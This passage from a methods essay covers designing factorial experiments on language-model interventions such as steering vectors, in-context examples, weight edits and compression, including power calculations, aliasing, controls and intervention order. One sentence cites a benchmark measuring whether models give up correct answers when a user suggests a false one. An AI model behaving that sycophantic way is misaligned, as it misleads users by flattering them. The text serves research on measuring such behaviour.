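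Egami and Imai (2019), in *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments*, faced this problem in a study of voters in Uganda, who chose between invented presidential candidates. The candidates differed in ethnicity, record, platform and education, and several of these factors had no natural baseline. Egami and Imai compare the effect of each combination with the average effects of its parts. In the steering example, the average effect is 0.6, so the effects under the three prompts differ from it by +0.4, 0 and −0.4. Changing the baseline does not alter the differences between interactions measured this way.

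An average effect depends on the mix of prompts. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) defines main effects as weighted averages, which would let a developer weight each kind of prompt by how often users send it. Egami and Imai note that averages may be of little use for finding the best combination of treatments. They may be of equally little use to a developer looking for the worst combination, who needs the results for each combination separately.

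### What goes wrong when cells are missing

A *fractional factorial* design saves runs by using only some of the cells, but it makes some effects impossible to tell apart, which statisticians call *aliasing*. *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (Pashley and Bind, 2019) explains this with three factors at two levels each, coded −1 and +1. The full design has eight cells. If no factors interact, the four cells in which the third factor's level equals the product of the other two are enough to estimate the main effects.

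Suppose the factors are steering, examples and an instruction. The log-odds are −2 with none of them. Steering adds 1, the examples add 2, and the two together add another 1. The instruction has no effect at all. The half fraction then gives these results:

| Steering | Examples | Instruction | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | −2 |
| No | Yes | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | No | −1 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 |

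The average log-odds are 0 with the instruction and −0.5 without it. This difference of 0.5 is the interaction between steering and examples, halved as Yates defined it, but it looks like an effect of the instruction. No analysis of these four cells could reveal the mistake, because a real effect of the instruction could produce the same numbers.

Fractional designs assume that interactions among many factors are small. In Pashley and Bind's example with six factors, half of the 64 cells are enough to separate main effects and two-factor interactions from each other, and the two-factor interactions are aliased only with four-factor ones. With four factors, even the best half fraction aliases the interaction between steering and examples with the interaction between system prompt and length, so the experiment can't tell them apart. An experimenter with these four factors who wants to save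 runs is better off using fewer levels and keeping all the combinations.

A full design can also become incomplete by accident, for example if the largest number of examples doesn't fit in the shortest context. Pashley and Bind show that when one of eight cells is missing, a simple estimate of a main effect can include a third of each of several interactions. Regression software drops the terms it can't estimate, and its usual output doesn't show clearly which effects have become mixed. Choosing levels that the model can handle in every combination is safer.

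### Why two doses are too few

Two levels of a dose can only define a straight line. A third can reveal curvature, and finding a threshold usually takes more. The invented table below shows how much each steering strength raises the log-odds of a behaviour:

| Steering strength | With no examples | With 64 examples | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
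| 3 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |

A two-by-two design comparing steering strengths 0 and 1 would show perfect additivity, while one comparing 0 and 2 would show that examples greatly weaken steering. Only the full grid shows that the effect rises and then falls as strength increases, and that it peaks at a lower strength when the prompt is longer. The persona experiments used a grid of 33 strengths, which was fine enough to show where additivity ended.

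Real sweeps have produced patterns this irregular. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat with five vectors at once, each in its own layer. They multiplied all five by a common factor, which they varied from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.05. Steering on immigration worked only when the factor was small. For agreeableness, small factors had the opposite of the intended effect. At large factors, the model gave the same answer to nearly every question, which pushed all the scores towards 50%.

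Weight edits can have thresholds too. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) edited facts in Llama 3 8B and compressed the model by storing its weights in 8, 4, 3 or 2 bits instead of 16. Edits deteriorated most steeply between 4 and 2 bits, so a researcher who compared only 16 bits with 8 could easily have concluded that compression was harmless.

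### Why interactions need so much data

Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, derives a rule of thumb for a balanced two-by-two. Suppose there are N runs, with N/4 in each cell, and results within a cell have a standard deviation of σ. The main effect of steering is the difference between two averages of N/2 runs each, so its standard error is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

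The interaction contrast combines four averages of N/4 runs each:

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the interaction is therefore twice that of the main effect. If the interaction is half the size of the main effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the main effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many runs. Halving the interaction contrast, as Yates did and as Dasgupta and colleagues do, doesn't change this, because it halves the standard error too.

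The number of runs needed to detect an interaction depends on its size relative to the main effect. Gelman assumes the interaction is half as large, as when steering adds 25 points on one prompt and 15 on another. If steering adds 30 and 10 points, the interaction is as large as the main effect and needs 4 times as many runs as the main effect does. If steering adds 40 and 0, the interaction needs no more runs than the main effect.

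Gelman calculates that an experiment sized to have an 80% chance of detecting its main effect has only about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. When the interaction reaches statistical significance, its estimate is on average more than three times the true size.

Researchers who have already tested a vector on neutral prompts can use a related calculation from the research-methods blog Data Colada. If 100 runs, half of them steered, were enough to detect the vector's effect, a two-by-two design needs 800 runs to test whether a long prompt reduces that effect by 70%. Smaller reductions require far more runs. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives total samples of 664, 2,656 and 10,624 for interactions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15 standard deviations.

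When the experimenter counts a behaviour in sampled answers and its rate is near 50%, σ is about 0.5. Detecting an interaction of 10 percentage points with 80% probability then takes about 3,100 independent runs, and detecting one of 5 points takes about 12,500. Reading probabilities directly reduces σ, as does using the same questions in every cell, which cancels out differences in difficulty between questions. The remaining noise still gives the interaction twice the standard error of the main effect.

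A large grid does not need this many runs in every cell, because many cells contribute to each estimate. Testing for a specific pattern also helps. The interaction between seven strengths and five numbers of examples has 6 × 4 = 24 separate components, and a joint test of them all has less power to detect a particular pattern than a test designed for it. The coefficient δ on the term m·N^(1−α), which was added to the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, summarises one plausible pattern in a single number. A plot of the residuals would show whether the real pattern is different.

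### The cost of leaving interactions out

Because interactions are hard to estimate, researchers often omit them from the analysis. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, found that 19 of 27 factorial experiments in leading economics journals omitted interactions. The simpler analysis has more statistical power if the interactions are zero, but it leads to incorrect inferences if they are not.

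In the earlier example with rates of 5%, 20%, 30% and 60%, an analysis without an interaction term would report only the average effect of steering. That average overstates steering's effect on the neutral prompt by 7.5 points, and more data would not correct the error.

A common compromise is to test for an interaction and drop it from the analysis if the result isn't significant. *PILAPS* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models grasp implied meaning, did this for prompting method. Prompting method did not interact significantly with the language of the test or the country where the developer was based (p = 0.75 and 0.36), so the main analysis treated its effect as additive. That may be right, but a test with a 10% chance of detecting an interaction will usually miss it. A confidence interval is more informative because it shows what sizes of interaction are compatible with the data.

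### Questions and wordings as samples

Researchers usually want to know how steering affects answers to a kind of question, not just to the 200 questions in their test, so they should treat those questions as a sample. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) did this in a two-by-two experiment that crossed prompt language with response language, using English and Norwegian. When the prompt was in English, English replies were about 224 words longer than Norwegian ones, but when the prompt was in Norwegian, the Norwegian replies were longer. The analysis gave each question its own random deviation from the average length. According to the paper, treating the questions as fixed would have overstated the statistical significance.

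Wordings are a sample too, and usually a much smaller one. If every question runs with every wording, the variance of the estimated interaction is roughly

s_q²/Q + s_w²/W + s_e²/(QW)

Here Q and W are the numbers of questions and wordings, s_q and s_w measure how much the interaction varies between questions and between wordings, and s_e is the remaining variation. Suppose s_q = 1, s_w = 0.5 and s_e = 1 in log-odds:

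| Questions | Wordings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.13 |

Adding 17 wordings cuts the standard error by more than half, while using ten times as many questions barely reduces it. An analysis that ignored the variation between wordings would report a standard error of 0.08 for the first row, making the result look almost four times as precise as it is.

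*AfriSyCo* (2026), which tested whether models give up correct answers when a user suggests a false one, fixed three prompt wordings in advance and averaged over them. This prevents researchers from picking the wording with the most striking result. But the paper notes that its margins of error do not cover untested wordings. Experiments also need several sets of in-context examples, fixed in advance and averaged over, since one set may be more persuasive than another.

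Models are harder to sample because there are few of them and many are related. *PILAPS* re-estimated its main interaction eight times, leaving out a different model each time. The estimate ranged from 0.38 to 0.61 and was always significant, so the interaction did not depend on any single model.

### Controls

Each control in the table rules out a different mistaken explanation:

| Control | Confusion it prevents |
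|---|---|
| Random vector of equal length | Mistaking the effect of any large disturbance for the effect of this direction |
| Neutral text as long as the examples | Mistaking the effect of length for the effect of evidence |
| Shuffled examples | Mistaking the effect of format and vocabulary for the effect of the demonstrated pattern |
| Measure of fluency | Mistaking a breakdown of the model for a loss of the behaviour |
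| Strengths set before the combined test | Mistaking a difference in tuning for an interaction |

Van der Weij and colleagues made their random vector by shuffling the numbers in the real one, which preserves its length, mean and spread. The experiment has to test this control vector with every kind of prompt, not just the neutral one. If a random vector also has less effect in long contexts, then long contexts weaken disturbances in general, and we can learn little about the behaviour from the interaction.

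Shuffling examples here means pairing each question with another question's answer. The prompt still contains the same questions and answers, but the answers no longer consistently follow the pattern, although about half of yes-or-no answers will still fit it by chance. Reordering intact examples is a separate control for position effects.

Fluency should be reported as a separate outcome for every cell. Discarding incoherent replies could bias the comparison between cells. If strong steering made half of the replies to long prompts incoherent, the remaining half might be the ones it had affected least, and steering would look weaker in long prompts than it was.

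*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) shows how to set the strength of an intervention before the main test. On 256 separate harmless prompts, the researchers measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the intervention. It averaged 0.003, 0.008, 0.031 and 0.128 at strengths of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They used 0.5, the largest of these strengths that kept the divergence at or below 0.10 for both adding and subtracting. Cegin and colleagues instead chose the best strength separately for each kind of prompt, which compares prompts at different strengths and favours strengths that did well by luck.

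### Several vectors or edits at once

A developer may want to steer for several traits at once, in which case each vector is a factor. Five vectors, each either on or off, make 32 cells. A fractional design that runs half of these cells can still separate all ten pairwise interactions, provided that interactions among three or more vectors are negligible.

Published experiments have mostly compared single vectors with whole combinations. Besides steering at separate layers, van der Weij and colleagues merged their five vectors into one and tested eight variants, taking the sum or the mean, using tuned or equal weights, and adding or subtracting the result. Most effects were smaller than with single vectors, and only myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, still changed substantially in the intended direction. For opposition to immigration, adding the merged vector generally lowered the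 score and subtracting it raised it.

Averaging five vectors leaves each with a fifth of its strength, so some of the shrinkage should occur even if the vectors don't interact. The reduced strength can't explain the reversals, which may arise because the vectors overlap. Testing only single vectors and the full combination can't show which pairs are responsible. Steering at separate layers kept the effects on myopia and wealth-seeking about as large as with single vectors.

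In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) combined up to four vectors for writing styles, such as rhetorical questions or a formal tone, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. With every method they tested, the text expressed the styles less as the number of vectors grew, and with four vectors most methods had no effect or a negative one. The method that produced the most coherent text averaged vectors of length one and multiplied the result by a fixed number, so going from two vectors to four halved the strength of each. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that the overall strength should have gone up.

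Two other methods kept each vector at or near the strength chosen for it individually. One applied the vectors at different layers, and the other first removed the overlap between them. Style scores were 16–29 points lower (out of 100) with two vectors than with one, and coherence averaged only 37–56. But Subbiah and colleagues had tuned each vector for the strongest style that kept average coherence at 75 or above. Some vectors may already have been so close to that limit that adding any second vector would have pushed coherence below it. Pairing each vector with a random one of the same length would show whether the styles themselves conflict.

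The order of interventions can matter. Two vectors added at the same layer give the same sum in either order, but adding a vector and capping a component can give different results depending on which comes first. If an activation's component is 1, adding 3 and then capping at 2 gives 2, while capping first and then adding 3 gives 4. A design with two such interventions therefore needs five cells: neither, each one alone, and both in each order.

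Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested whether order matters in 417 combinations of knowledge editing, compression and unlearning. They measured the error in the better order and the difference between the two orders. The most extreme case combined edits made by LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, with gradient ascent, an unlearning method that trains the model to make unwanted text less likely. The edits succeeded completely in one order and failed completely in the other. With RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs the model's activations on the unwanted topic, order changed edit success by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

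The best order also differed between similar methods. GPTQ and AWQ both store weights in fewer bits, but editing first worked better with GPTQ, while compressing first worked better with AWQ. General ability scores did not reveal these differences. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues combined MEMIT with a method that sets a quarter of the weights to zero, the order changed edit success by 0.24 but barely changed the MMLU score.
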